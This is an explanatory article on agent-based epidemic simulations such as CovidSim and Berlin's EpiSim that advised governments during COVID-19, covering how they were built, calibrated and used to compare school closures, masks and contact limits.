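# Agent-based epidemic models as advice to governments during COVID-19

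## What agent-based epidemic models are and which governments used them

An agent-based epidemic model is a computer simulation of an infectious disease that tracks where each person in a population lives, where they spend the day, whom they meet and whether they catch the infection. Many epidemiologists call it an individual-based model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups in Britain, Germany, Austria, Australia and other countries ran such simulations and gave the results to governments deciding on school closures, limits on contact, masks and the order of vaccination.

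### The question in March 2020

By 16 March 2020 health authorities had confirmed 164,837 cases and 6,470 deaths worldwide, and no vaccine existed. Governments had to rely on non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures against infection other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools or requiring masks. Ministers had to decide before anyone could test what would happen if they closed schools or if people halved their contacts. There were few precedents. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College London paper usually called Report 9, cited American cities that closed schools, churches and bars in the influenza pandemic of 1918, and China and South Korea, which had just reduced their case numbers. These examples did not show how large the effect of closing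 schools would be in London or Berlin.

The most important quantity in such decisions is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that R was 2.4 for the uncontrolled virus and that an average of 6.5 days passed between one infection and the next. At that rate, 100 infected people infect 240 others, who infect 576, and the fourth round of infections, 26 days after the start, contains about 3,300 people. If everyone halves their contacts and infections fall in proportion, R drops to 1.2 and the fourth round contains about 207 people, so the epidemic still grows, but far more slowly. If people cut their contacts by two thirds, R drops to 0.8, the fourth round contains about 41 people, and the epidemic is dying out. The epidemic shrinks only if R is below 1, which requires contacts to fall by more than about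 58% from their original level.

This kind of growth is exponential because each round multiplies the last. Chang, Harding and colleagues (2020) reported in *Modelling transmission and control of the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* that confirmed cases in Australia were doubling every three days in March 2020. At that rate, a government that waits one week to act faces about five times as many cases.

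The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that halving contacts halves infections. People reduce some contacts more than others. They still live with their families, and children whose schools have closed still meet other people. To answer the ministers' question, a modeller needs a description of who meets whom.

### Compartmental models

The older and simpler kind of epidemic model has very little of that. A compartmental model tracks only how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, not who they are. The best-known version takes its name, SIR, from those three groups (its R stands for "recovered", not for the reproduction number). Two rules drive it:

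- new infections per day = β × I × S / N
- recoveries per day = γ × I

Here S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people and N the whole population. β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. At the start, R equals β divided by γ. If β is 0.4 and γ is one sixth, R is 2.4, and 100 infectious people infect 40 others on the first day while about 17 recover. The computer updates the three totals and repeats the step for the next day. As the number of susceptible people falls, each infectious person infects fewer others, and case numbers start to fall once about 58% of the population has had the disease.

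The main advantage of this model is speed. Halving contacts means halving β, and a laptop computes the new curve immediately. *Predicting the effects of COVID-19 related interventions in urban settings* (Müller, Balmer and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the German model EpiSim, notes that the computing time does not depend on population size, so a modeller can simulate a country or a continent as easily as a town. Because the model has so few unknown values, it is also fairly easy to see which assumption produced which result.

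To represent school closures in a compartmental model, the modeller must first work out how much they reduce β, which was what ministers were asking. Many modellers split the population into age groups with different contact rates, but each new attribute multiplies the number of compartments. Nine age groups, four kinds of daily routine and five stages of disease already make 180. Within each compartment everyone mixes evenly and runs the same risk, a limit that Scott, Palmer and colleagues (2020) stressed in *Modelling the impact of relaxing COVID‐19 control measures*, a study of the Australian state of Victoria. Müller and colleagues add that mechanical effects, such as a mask reducing the amount of virus a person breathes in, are hard to build into a compartmental model.

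### Agent-based models

An agent-based epidemic model represents people individually. *Agent-based modeling for realistic reproduction of human mobility and contact behavior* (Kerkmann, Korf and colleagues, 2024) defines such a model as a finite number of agents in a shared environment. Each agent has a finite list of features, such as age, current location and stage of infection. Agents interact with one another and with the environment according to rules, and their features change through those interactions or with time.

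The agents form a synthetic population, a set of artificial people whose ages, homes, jobs and daily movements statistically match those of a real population. Report 9, for example, used census data to assign ages and household sizes, data on class sizes and staffing to generate schools, and data on commuting distances to locate workplaces. No agent corresponds to a living person, but the simulated country has about the right number of older people living alone and children in classes of thirty.

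Covasim (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) is a closely documented example. It first creates the agents and links them to the people they meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. It then simulates the epidemic one day at a time. Each day, it advances the illness of each sick agent, applies whatever measures are in force, and goes through the contacts of every infectious agent. For each contact, it calculates a probability of infection and draws a random number to decide whether infection occurs. The default probability is about 5% per day for someone in the same household, 1% for a colleague or classmate and 0.5% for a contact in the community. If those rates held constant for eight days, an infectious person would have about a one in three chance of infecting a given household member and a one in thirteen chance of infecting a given colleague.

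Each infection in the model depends on chance, so two runs with identical settings give different results. Modellers therefore repeat the run and report an average or a range. Chang and colleagues generally used 20 runs per scenario, and Scott and colleagues showed the spread of results across 100 runs.

An agent-based model represents a school closure as a change to particular contacts. Ferguson and colleagues removed the contacts in all schools and three quarters of universities, then assumed that students' families would have 50% more contact at home and that contacts in the community would rise by 25%. The simulation then calculates the effect on R. Modellers still have to supply the assumptions about what families do instead, but each is a separate number that a sceptic can dispute.

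The case for agent-based models is strongest for measures that depend on links between individuals, and contact tracing is the clearest example. *OpenABM-Covid19* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2021) presents a University of Oxford model that records every meeting between agents, which a compartmental model does not. Researchers can use it to test an app that warns an infected person's contacts, including the effects of late test results and of people ignoring the warning. The technology division of Britain's National Health Service was the first to use the model, in April 2020, when it was designing such an app.

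Hinch and colleagues warn that agent-based models are complicated to program, have many parameters and can take so much computing that researchers explore only a few combinations of assumptions. Better software has eased the computing problem. Chang and colleagues used a high-performance system with 4,264 processor cores, whereas many Covasim scenarios finish on an ordinary laptop in under a minute. Part of the reduction comes from limiting which agents can meet. If any agent could meet any other, the work would grow with the square of the population. Kerkmann and colleagues let agents infect only those in the same place at the same time, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

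Better engineering does less to reduce the models' need for numerical inputs. When Scott and colleagues wanted to compare reopening pubs with reopening schools, they needed the risk of infection on public transport relative to the risk at home, which no published study had measured. They asked a panel of experts, whose estimates varied widely. They argued that leaving public transport out, or treating a fellow passenger like a member of the household, would have been a larger unsupported assumption than using the panel's estimates. That is reasonable, but it means a simulation can be detailed without having detailed evidence behind it.

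### Calibration, verification and validation

Whether anyone should believe such a simulation depends on several kinds of check, which are easy to confuse.

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's unknown values until its output matches observed data. Report 9 adjusted the rate at which infected people first appeared in Britain until the simulated total of deaths matched the actual total on 14 March 2020. A model should at least be able to match past deaths, but the deaths up to that date give no information about how people behave once schools close.

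*Verification* means checking that the code does what its authors meant it to do. Hinch and colleagues, for instance, published their model with more than 200 software tests.

*Validation* means checking a model against evidence not used to build or calibrate it. Chang and colleagues finished calibrating their Australian model by 24 March 2020 and then compared it with the epidemic up to late June. The simulation came close to the number of cases and the timing of the peak. This was not quite a blind test, because they had simulated several levels of compliance with distancing and the match was with the 90% level, which fitted best.

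Modellers use these words loosely. Jahn, Sroczynski and colleagues (2021) count debugging as "internal validation" in *Targeted COVID-19 Vaccination (TAV-COVID) Considering Limited Vaccination Capacities*, the study behind the Austrian vaccination advice, and Hinch and colleagues also file their software tests under validation. Both are verification in the sense given here, and a model can pass such tests even if its assumptions about the virus are wrong.

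### Scenarios and forecasts

A *forecast* states what is expected to happen, such as "hospitals will admit about 1,000 patients next Friday". A *scenario* describes what would follow in a model if stated assumptions held, without claiming that they will hold. Report 9's widely quoted figure of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain came from a scenario in which the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. Report 9 called that case unlikely, but it made the distinction harder to see by introducing the figure with the words "we would predict".

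The British government's advisers later tried to settle the terminology. SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the government's emergency scientific advisory group, SAGE, collected results from several universities. The government guide *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021) distinguishes scenarios from the subgroup's regular medium-term projections, which showed where hospital admissions and deaths would go if recent trends continued. SPI-M-O had already warned in its *COVID-19 medium-term projections explainer* (2020) that these projections were "not forecasts or predictions" either. A third product, the reasonable worst case, used deliberately pessimistic assumptions so that hospitals and ministries could plan for severe outcomes.

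The guide also argues that comparing a scenario with what happened afterwards is less informative about the modelling than about the effects of the decision and the forces driving the epidemic. If a government sees a frightening scenario and closes the schools, a low death toll does not refute the scenario. But the same argument can be used to defend a bad model as well as a good one, because events cannot refute a scenario whose conditions never occur. A fair test has to examine the assumptions themselves, or rerun the model with the measures and behaviour that actually occurred.

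### Who built the models, and for whom

Most of these models were adapted from simulations that existed before 2020, so they could produce results within weeks. Imperial College's CovidSim and the University of Sydney's AMTraC-19 grew out of simulations of pandemic influenza. MATSim-EpiSim (EpiSim) came from transport research. A group at the Technical University (TU) of Berlin already had a simulation of how people travel through a city, and added a first infection model to it within two weeks.

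Researchers applied three separate models to Australia. Chang and colleagues used AMTraC-19 to study distancing and school closures. The Burnet Institute in Melbourne worked with the Institute for Disease Modeling in the United States on Covasim and applied it to Victoria. A consortium led by the Doherty Institute, also in Melbourne, modelled the vaccine coverage at which the country could reopen. Its results appeared first in the *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021) and later in a journal article, *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans* (Conway, Walker and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the method.

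| Model | Builders | Government | Question | Builders' own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidSim | Imperial College London | Britain | Is it enough to slow the epidemic, or must R go below 1? | Individual-based simulation model |
| EpiSim | TU Berlin, with the company Senozon | Germany (federal) | What do fewer activities, closed schools, masks and vaccination each do to infections? | Agent-based simulation |
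| Austrian vaccination model | UMIT in Tyrol, TU Wien and the company dwh | Austria | Who should get the first vaccine doses? | Agent-based population model |
| AMTraC-19 | University of Sydney | Australia (federal) | How many people must keep their distance, and do school closures help? | Agent-based model |
| Covasim | Institute for Disease Modeling and Burnet Institute | Australia (applied to Victoria) | Which restrictions are safest to lift first? | Agent-based model |
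| Doherty model | Consortium led by the Doherty Institute | Australia (National Cabinet) | What vaccine coverage allows reopening? | Agent-based or individual-based model |

All six follow individuals, but they differ widely in detail. EpiSim's agents move between buildings, buses and trains during the day. Agents in the Doherty model meet according to contact rates between age groups. The 2021 report treats the virus as spreading evenly across the whole continent, an assumption the team called "evidently coarse". The report's widely used estimates of how far vaccination would lower transmission came from a separate calculation, which supplied the starting values for the agent-based simulation. Australia's Department of Health ran its own agent-based model of the vaccine rollout and passed the output to the consortium.

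No government relied on these models alone. SPI-M-O compared results from several groups using different methods, then agreed on a joint position. Scott and colleagues note that simpler, population-level models supported Australia's first distancing rules.

Most claims that these models influenced governments come from the people who built them. Müller and colleagues write that EpiSim is "regularly used to advise the German federal government", and Ferguson and colleagues write that their results had informed policy in Britain and elsewhere. In some cases there was a formal tie to government. The Australian government commissioned the Doherty work, according to the Doherty Institute (2021), and a co-author of the Austrian study worked at the health ministry. Even a commission does not show that the results influenced policy.

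What the models contributed to policy is a separate question from how much they deserved to be trusted, because a ministry can act on a poor model or ignore a good one. Minutes, official reports and the recollections of those involved can help show what the models contributed. Judging how far to trust them requires checking the code, rerunning the models, testing their assumptions and comparing their results with later events.

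## How movement data become simulated infections

The German model EpiSim and the British model CovidSim differ most in how they represent who meets whom. CovidSim's builders used statistics on households, schools and workplaces, while EpiSim's builders used movement records they already had for their traffic simulation, MATSim. EpiSim uses phone records to construct people's daily schedules, determines from those schedules who shares a room, simulates the resulting infections, and then calculates how many hospital beds are needed.

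The TU Berlin group published full descriptions of EpiSim in July 2020, November 2020 and October 2021, and changed important assumptions each time. The account below follows the 2021 paper unless an earlier version is named.

### From phone records to daily schedules

Transport planners describe a person's day as an activity chain, a sequence such as home, work, shop, home, with a time and a place for each stop. The company Senozon produced activity chains for as many synthetic people as Germany has inhabitants. It could not simply copy the movements of real phone users, because German privacy rules prevent network operators from following one device for longer than eight hours. It therefore built the chains in steps:

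1. From census data, it created artificial residents, each with a home, an age, a gender and an employment status.
2. From the signals that phones exchange with masts, it worked out when users stayed somewhere and when they travelled. It guessed the type of each activity from the time of day and the land use around the mast, then deleted the locations.
3. For each artificial resident, it selected at least 30 of these patterns from phone users with similar characteristics and drew one at random.
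4. It assigned places to the activities outside the home, using travel times and the hourly flows of people between districts.

The flows across the city come from phone data, although no chain reproduces a real person's day. The chains also include the times when each simulated person boards and leaves a bus or train, which few epidemic models do.

The data had limits that matter more for an epidemic than for traffic. Each chain covers a single day, so an agent repeats the same weekday five times, then a Saturday, then a Sunday. Müller, Balmer and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19 based on a traffic simulation* that this probably understates how much people mix. The data also contained no separate facilities for elderly people, because traffic planners had never needed them. This is a serious gap when modelling a disease that put old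 people in hospital far more often than young ones.

The group had planned to cover all of Germany but mostly simulated the Berlin metropolitan area, with about five million people. To get results quickly, it simulated a random quarter of them and scaled up the output. A run then took less than ten hours. A test with the whole population showed no major differences.

### Who shares a room

The movement data show which building, or sometimes which block, a person was in, but not which room. The team split the residents of each residential building into households of realistic size, with at most six people. It divided every other building into 20 spaces, so two people in the same office block at the same time have a one in twenty chance of sharing a room. The team chose 20 because that gave about as many contacts per person as contact tracers found.

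The model randomly assigns people to new rooms every day. This works well for trains, where passengers sit next to different people each morning, but poorly for offices, where people tend to meet the same colleagues. The team knew this but kept the simpler rule to avoid adding more free parameters.

The July 2020 version of the model, which Müller, Balmer and colleagues described in *Using mobile phone data for epidemiological simulations of lockdowns*, did not represent rooms. Whenever an agent left a place, the model selected up to three other people and checked for infection between the agent and each of them. Raising the limit from three to ten made no noticeable difference once the researchers had recalibrated the model.

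### The infection formula

For each susceptible person who shares a room or vehicle with infectious people, EpiSim calculates a probability of infection:

p = 1 − exp(−Θ · Σ sh · ci · in · τ)

- **p** is the probability that the susceptible person catches the virus during this time step.
- **Σ** means that the computer adds up the product that follows it for every infectious person present.
- **sh** is the shedding rate, the amount of virus the infectious person gives off. Its normal value is 1, and a mask lowers it.
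- **ci** is the contact intensity, which depends on the size of the room and how often its air changes.
- **in** is the intake, the share of the virus in the air that the susceptible person breathes in. Its normal value is also 1, and a mask lowers it.
- **τ** (tau) is the time the two people spend together, which comes from the activity chains.
- **Θ** (theta) is the calibration parameter, a single number that converts exposure into a probability of infection.

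The formula comes from Timo Smieszek, who had earlier built an influenza model on Swiss movement data. It uses an exponential function because each moment in the room carries a small chance of infection, and the probability of escaping infection over the whole visit is the product of the probabilities of escaping it in each moment. For short visits, p is nearly proportional to exposure. If the number after the minus sign is 0.05, p is 4.9%, and doubling the length of the visit raises the number to 0.1 and p to 9.5%. The curve flattens at high exposure, where a value of 2 gives 86%, and p never exceeds 100%.

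Nobody knew how many inhaled virus particles it took to infect a person, so the team could not calculate Θ from biology and instead adjusted it until the simulated epidemic resembled Berlin's. Like β in a compartmental model, Θ scales the risk of every contact by the same proportion. Differences in risk between a classroom, an office and a train must therefore come from the other terms, especially ci.

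### Contact intensity: floor space and fresh air

Müller and colleagues assume that the virus travels mainly in fine droplets that spread evenly through a room. Doubling either the size of the room or the rate at which fresh air replaces stale air halves the average concentration of virus in the air. They therefore calculate contact intensity as 1 divided by the product of room size and air changes per hour.

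The activity chains don't include room sizes, so the team estimated them. It took the largest number of people in a building during the day, divided that by 20 to account for separate rooms, and multiplied the result by a typical floor space per person, taken from building regulations and similar sources. A classroom for 25 people at 2 square metres each has 50 square metres, and a flat for three people at 22 square metres each has 66. Both have 0.5 air changes per hour, so the contact intensity is 1 / (50 × 0.5) = 0.04 in the classroom and 1 / (66 × 0.5) = 0.03 in the flat. An hour with an infectious classmate is therefore only about a third riskier for each person in the room than an hour at home with an infectious relative.

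The classroom is much more dangerous overall because it exposes 24 people instead of two. To compare settings, the team therefore took the number of people out of the formula and calculated a normalised intensity, 1 / (floor space per person × air changes per hour). This is 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1 for a school and 1 / (22 × 0.5) = 1/11 for a home. Since the air exchange is equal, the school's intensity is 11 times higher only because each person has 2 square metres instead of 22.

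| Activity | Floor space per person (m²) | Air changes per hour, old / new buildings or vehicles | Assumed share of old | Intensity relative to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 22 | 0.5 / 0.5 | – | 1 |
| School and day care | 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 100% | 11 |
| University | 4 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Public transport | 0.33 | 2 / 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Leisure | 1.25 | 0.5 / 10 | 50% | 9.24 |
| Work | 10 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 50% | 1.47 |
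| Shopping | 10 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 10% | 0.88 |

These values describe rooms at their fullest. In the model, a half-empty bus stays the same size but has fewer passengers, so each passenger's total risk is lower.

The leisure figure is the most doubtful. Leisure includes restaurants, visits to friends and much else, but its floor space comes from a planning guide for canteens. Its air exchange is an average of two extremes. The intensity would be 17.6 in an old building and 0.88 in a new one. The team estimated that half of the buildings are old, which gives the published 9.24. If a quarter were old, the figure would be about 5.1.

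That estimate has a large effect because people spend a lot of time on leisure. Averaged over the population and the week, the chains contain 1.67 hours of leisure a day and 1.83 hours of work. In the July 2020 version, where every contact had the same intensity, the two counted about equally. Multiplying these hours by the later intensities gives 15.4 for leisure and 2.7 for work. Müller and colleagues note that if an intensity is twice too high, the simulated infections in that setting are also about twice too high. They left out speech volume and exercise, although they knew that both affect how much virus people release.

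### Masks and children

A mask works in the formula by lowering sh for the person who wears it while infectious and in for the person who wears it while susceptible. If both wear one, the two factors multiply:

- Cloth masks: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so 30% of the original exposure remains.
- Surgical masks: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 9% remains.
- N95 masks (close-fitting respirators, similar to the European FFP2): 0.15 × 0.025 = 0.00375, so less than 0.4% remains.

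The N95 figure depends heavily on everyone wearing the mask properly. If 90% of people wear one and 10% wear nothing, the average shedding factor is 0.235 and the average intake factor 0.1225, so about 2.9% of the exposure remains. That is nearly eight times as much as with full compliance, though still very low. Müller and colleagues also cite a review that implies an intake factor of about 0.05 instead of 0.025. Their results for N95 masks assume full efficiency, which they doubt untrained people can achieve.

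People under 20 also have lower factors, with an infectivity of 0.85 and a susceptibility of 0.45, compared with 1 for both in adults. One source for these values was a study of households in Bnei Brak, Israel. When one child meets another, the two factors multiply to about 0.38, so the school's intensity of 11 is equivalent to about 4.2 between adults.

The team also supported these reductions with a test in the November 2020 version. Without them, the simulated epidemic after Berlin's schools reopened in August was much stronger than the real one. Müller and colleagues took this as confirmation that children are less infectious and less susceptible. This evidence is weak, because overestimating contact intensity in classrooms would have produced the same mismatch. The household data are better evidence because they do not depend on how EpiSim models schools.

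### From infection to hospital

An infected agent passes through a series of states. It is first *exposed*, meaning infected but not yet able to infect others, then *infectious*. It then either recovers or starts *showing symptoms*. Some agents become *seriously sick* and need a hospital, or *critical* and need intensive care. The computer draws each agent's time between states from a skewed distribution in which most people take a few days and some take much longer. In the July 2020 version, the median was 3.5 days from exposure to infectiousness and another two days to symptoms. Agents can infect others for at most four days after they become infectious.

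The chance of moving to a worse state depends on age. The team took the percentages from a table in Report 9. Among people with symptoms, 0.1% of children under ten and 27.3% of people aged 80 or over need hospital care. Of those hospital patients, 5% of the children and 70.9% of the older group need intensive care. The German model thus depended on the British one for its estimate of severity, although the Berlin team later changed the hospital figures.

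### Fitting the model to Berlin

The team then had to find a value of Θ that reproduced the epidemic in Berlin. For the main results, Müller and colleagues compared the simulated curves with the reported ones by eye. They added one element at a time, so their paper shows where the simulation failed.

With no restrictions, the simulated epidemic grew exponentially, peaked and declined, as in a compartmental model. The team tried four values of Θ, and two of them, 1.0 and 1.2 times a reference value, matched the first weeks of reported cases. At this stage the team also had to guess when the first infection happened.

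**Imported cases.** The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, published weekly counts of people who had caught the virus abroad. The team scaled these to Berlin's population, moved them back a week to allow for reporting delays, and multiplied them by four to allow for missed cases. These imports were enough to start the first wave in the model, so the team no longer had to guess a starting date. But the number of infected travellers arriving from places where the epidemic was further ahead grew exponentially, so the early curve looked much the same whatever the value of Θ, and the team could no longer use it to find the right value.

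The November 2020 version includes the opposite experiment, in which the team replaced the real imports with a constant four cases a day and raised Θ until the growth in March matched. Simulated infections in the following months were then far too high. This is good evidence that imports drove part of the early growth, and that a model without them would overestimate how fast the virus spread within the city.

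The phone data showed how much less time people spent outside their homes, but not reliably what they were doing there, because the activity-recognition software worked badly during the pandemic. For example, it still detected education after 15 March, although Berlin's schools and universities had closed. The team therefore calculated one weekly average for all activities outside the home and applied it to everything except education, for which it followed the government's orders. For a 30% reduction, the model deleted each activity, and the journey to it, with a probability of 30%. It redrew the deletions every day, so if work was cut by 50%, a different half of the workforce went to work each day.

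Even with this large reduction, simulated infections did not fall as fast as real ones in spring. In July 2020 the team had dealt with the same gap by lowering the contact intensity of everything outside the home to 0.32 of its earlier value. A search program chose that number, and it chose 7 March as the starting date from a range of 3 to 9 March. The date agreed with a separate statistical analysis of German case numbers, but the size of the cut came only from fitting the model. A permanently lower Θ would also have closed the gap in spring, and the team had used one in early simulations. The 2021 paper rejects it because a model with such a low Θ misses the second wave in autumn.

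The team next proposed that people had moved their leisure outdoors as the weather improved. It divided the probability of infection by ten for outdoor activities and made the outdoor share of leisure depend on each day's maximum temperature. In the November 2020 version, the share had depended on the date, with 80% of leisure outdoors from mid-April to mid-September and 10% in winter. In the later version, all leisure that can take place outdoors does so on days more than 5°C above a threshold temperature, and all leisure is indoors on days more than 5°C below it. Between those points, the outdoor share changes linearly with temperature.

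The team first set the threshold at 17.5°C for the whole year. The simulation failed again, because either infections fell too slowly in spring or the second wave came too late and rose too gently. Other thresholds that were equal in spring and autumn failed in the same way. A threshold of 17.5°C in spring that rose steadily to 25°C in autumn worked, with Θ between 0.6 and 0.8 of the reference value.

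Under the two thresholds, three quarters of leisure is outdoors on a spring day with a maximum of 20°C, but all of it is indoors on an autumn day with the same maximum, which makes it about three times as risky. Müller and colleagues call a lower threshold in spring "behaviorally plausible in Germany", and many people do sit outside on the first mild day in April but not on an equally mild day in October. But the survey they cite shows only that Germans take about 80% of their physical exercise outdoors in summer and 10% in winter, which is no reason to pick 25°C. The team chose that figure after the real second wave had arrived earlier than its model had predicted.

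Müller and colleagues tested other explanations. Both school reopenings and infections brought back from summer holidays made simulated hospital numbers rise in mid-August, but the real numbers rose in early September. They also concede that the virus may be seasonal for other reasons, in which case their outdoor rule would include those effects too. The fit shows that explaining Berlin's second wave requires something that increased transmission in early autumn, but not that people moving indoors was the cause, or how large that effect was.

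By this point the model already matched the data reasonably well, but the team added masks, contact tracing and infections imported over the summer because all three had plainly existed. Berlin's public transport company supplied daily counts of passengers wearing masks, and the team assumed the same rates in shops. For contact tracing, the November 2020 version assumed that health offices reached 60% of an infected person's traceable contacts four days after symptoms began. It also assumed that they could handle 30 cases a day until mid-June and 200 a day after that.

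With both masks and contact tracing included, the simulated second wave again came too late. Adding infections among returning holidaymakers made it come earlier. The team halved the official summer counts of these infections, whereas it had multiplied the spring counts by four. One argument for halving them was that many returning travellers had to take tests and stay at home, so fewer of them infected anyone.

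In the November 2020 paper, the team concluded that all elements of the model were necessary to reproduce events. The tests behind that conclusion are weaker than they seem, because the team left Θ unchanged when it removed masks, contact tracing or the lower factors for children. A model will usually fit worse if its builders remove one part and adjust nothing else. The 2021 paper is more cautious and says that a good calibration would have been possible without masks, tracing and summer imports.

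A single value of Θ covers the entire period from February to the autumn, which is the finished model's one real strength. The ups and downs come from activity, weather, imports and measures, and the team no longer lowers the risk of contacts on a chosen date. Besides calibrating Θ and the temperature thresholds, Müller and colleagues adjusted the summer imports and, as it turned out, the hospitalisation rates to fit Berlin's curves, so their claim that data drove everything else is too generous.

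### Hospital patients and unreported cases

The two 2020 versions used reported cases as the main calibration target. The 2021 version prioritizes the number of COVID-19 patients in Berlin's hospitals and uses reported cases only to choose between otherwise equal alternatives. The authorities had changed their testing rules several times, so a rise in cases could mean more infections or simply more tests. People ill enough to need a hospital bed were much more likely to appear in the statistics, whichever rules applied.

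Hospital data alone are not enough to work out how many people were infected, because the number of patients also depends on the share of infected people who need a hospital. If 100 people need a bed, there were 1,000 infected people if that share is 10%, but 2,000 if it is 5%.

The team found that Report 9's hospitalisation rates gave too many hospital patients between August and October. It could not reduce the simulated infections, which were already close to the number of reported cases and could not sensibly fall below it, so it halved the rates. But the halved rates also applied to spring. To match the number of hospital patients then, the simulation needed about eight times as many people with symptoms as the authorities had reported, plus infections without symptoms. The model could not fit the case numbers for the whole period with a constant Θ.

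| Version | Main target | Extra explanation for falling infections in spring | Hospitalisation rates compared with Report 9 | Assumed unreported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Reported cases | Contact intensity outside the home cut to 0.32 on 7 March | Multiplied by 1.6 | One third of new infections |
| November 2020 | Reported cases | Outdoor leisure by calendar date | Unchanged | Few |
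| October 2021 | Hospital patients | Outdoor leisure by temperature | Halved | Spring cases with symptoms about eight times the reported number |

The hospitalisation rate fell by a factor of more than three between the first version and the last. For people over 80 with symptoms, it was about 44% in July 2020 and 14% in the 2021 paper. Each version could be made to fit the hospital data of its time, so a good fit is little evidence that the rate was right.

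This uncertainty was less of a problem than one might expect for the questions ministers were asking in 2020. While only a few percent of the population had been infected, almost everybody was still susceptible, so the speed of the epidemic depended on contacts rather than on the number of past infections. Müller and colleagues make this argument and add that it would no longer hold once immunity became widespread. An adviser could therefore be more confident in the model's comparisons of measures than in its estimate of how many Berliners had been infected.

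### How CovidSim represents contacts

In CovidSim, Ferguson and colleagues assigned each simulated person to a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace at the start of the simulation, but gave no one a daily schedule. Infections occur in those places or through random contacts in the wider community, which depend on how far apart two people are. In Britain, the group placed schools at random in proportion to population density, according to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, a comparison of several models.

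Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran the released version of the code for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). They describe a network in which people mainly have contact with their own age group and with family, teachers and carers. The chance of infection depends on the length and closeness of the contact and on the stage of the disease, as in EpiSim. But the modellers set the amount of contact in each kind of place and checked it against surveys of social mixing. With the settings in Report 9, about one third of transmission took place in households, one third in schools and workplaces, and one third in the community. EpiSim has no target for these shares, which follow from hours, floor space and ventilation.

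CovidSim began as an influenza model, and this affected how it represented schools. Ferguson and colleagues set contacts per person in schools at twice the level elsewhere, because this reproduced how often children had caught influenza in past pandemics. Müller and colleagues also gave schools a high contact intensity, but lowered it with the factors for children, and warned that an influenza model would need different factors. In March 2020 there was little evidence on children and the new virus, so starting from influenza was defensible, but it built an assumption about influenza into the advice on closing schools.

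The two models also differ on when people become infectious. In Report 9, people who develop symptoms become infectious 12 hours before the symptoms start, compared with a median of two days before in the July 2020 version of EpiSim. This affects any policy that asks people to stay at home once they feel ill, because more of the infections in EpiSim happen before symptoms start.

CovidSim represents other policies as it does school closures, by percentage changes in contacts that the British team had to choose in advance:

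| Policy in Report 9 | Contacts at home | Contacts at work | Contacts in the community | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of people with symptoms for 7 days | Unchanged | −75% | −75% | 70% |
| Quarantine of their households for 14 days | Doubled | Members stay at home | −75% | 50% |
| Distancing by people over 70 | +25% | −50% | −75% | 75% |
| Distancing by the whole population | +25% | −25% | −75% | All households |

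The calculation for mass gatherings was simpler still. *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), a paper for SAGE dated 5 March from Imperial College's MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, estimated that bars, restaurants, cinemas, sports events and similar venues accounted for 5.3% of the hours people spent outside home, school and work. It assumed that the risk there was three times as high as in other activities, and concluded that closing them might cut community transmission by 16%, roughly three times 5.3%. If the community accounts for a third of all transmission, that is about 5% of the total. EpiSim's leisure category is much wider, since it also includes visits to friends, and its contact intensity is more than nine times that of a home. The two models could therefore give a government very different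 impressions of how much it would gain by restricting people's social lives.

The Berlin team had a clear advantage in reconstructing the past because it could use phone data to measure how much people had cut their activities, including cuts they made before the government ordered any. The British team had to assume a compliance rate. But CovidSim accounts for people who give up one kind of contact and have more of another. EpiSim removes a cancelled activity without replacing it, so a simulated person who stays away from the office spends no extra time with family. That probably makes staying at home look somewhat more effective than it was.

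Phone data also cover only past movement, so the Berlin team had to assume a future level of activity in its projections, just as the British team had assumed a level of compliance in March 2020.

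## What the simulations said about contacts, schools and masks

After fitting EpiSim to the epidemic, the Berlin team could test measures one at a time. This was not possible in the real city, which closed its schools, clubs and bars on the same day in March 2020, when people were already cutting back on everything else. Müller and colleagues ran the model without restrictions, then with a single measure introduced on 1 April 2020, and compared the weekly average of R in the two runs a week after that date. They did this for closures, for partial attendance, and for masks, assuming that 90% of people wore them.

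The simulation records where each infection takes place, so R can be split by activity. If schools contribute 0.15, 100 newly infectious people infect 15 others at school. Only about one Berliner in ten is a pupil. If pupils make up the same share of those 100 people, each of them infects 1.5 people at school on average.

### What each activity contributes

| Activity | No measures | 75% attend | 50% attend | 90% wear cloth masks | 90% wear N95 masks |
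|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.44 | – | – | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Work | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Schools | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| Day care | 0.02 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Universities | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| Shops and errands | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Leisure in winter | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Leisure in summer | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
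| Public transport | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

With winter leisure and no measures, the contributions add up to 2.26, so the epidemic grows quickly. In the summer of 2020, according to the team, schools, universities and day care were closed and people wore masks in shops and on public transport. The contributions are then 0.44 for home, 0.17 for work, 0.03 for shopping, 0.20 for summer leisure and 0.04 for transport. They add up to 0.88, so the epidemic shrinks, although people still go to work without masks.

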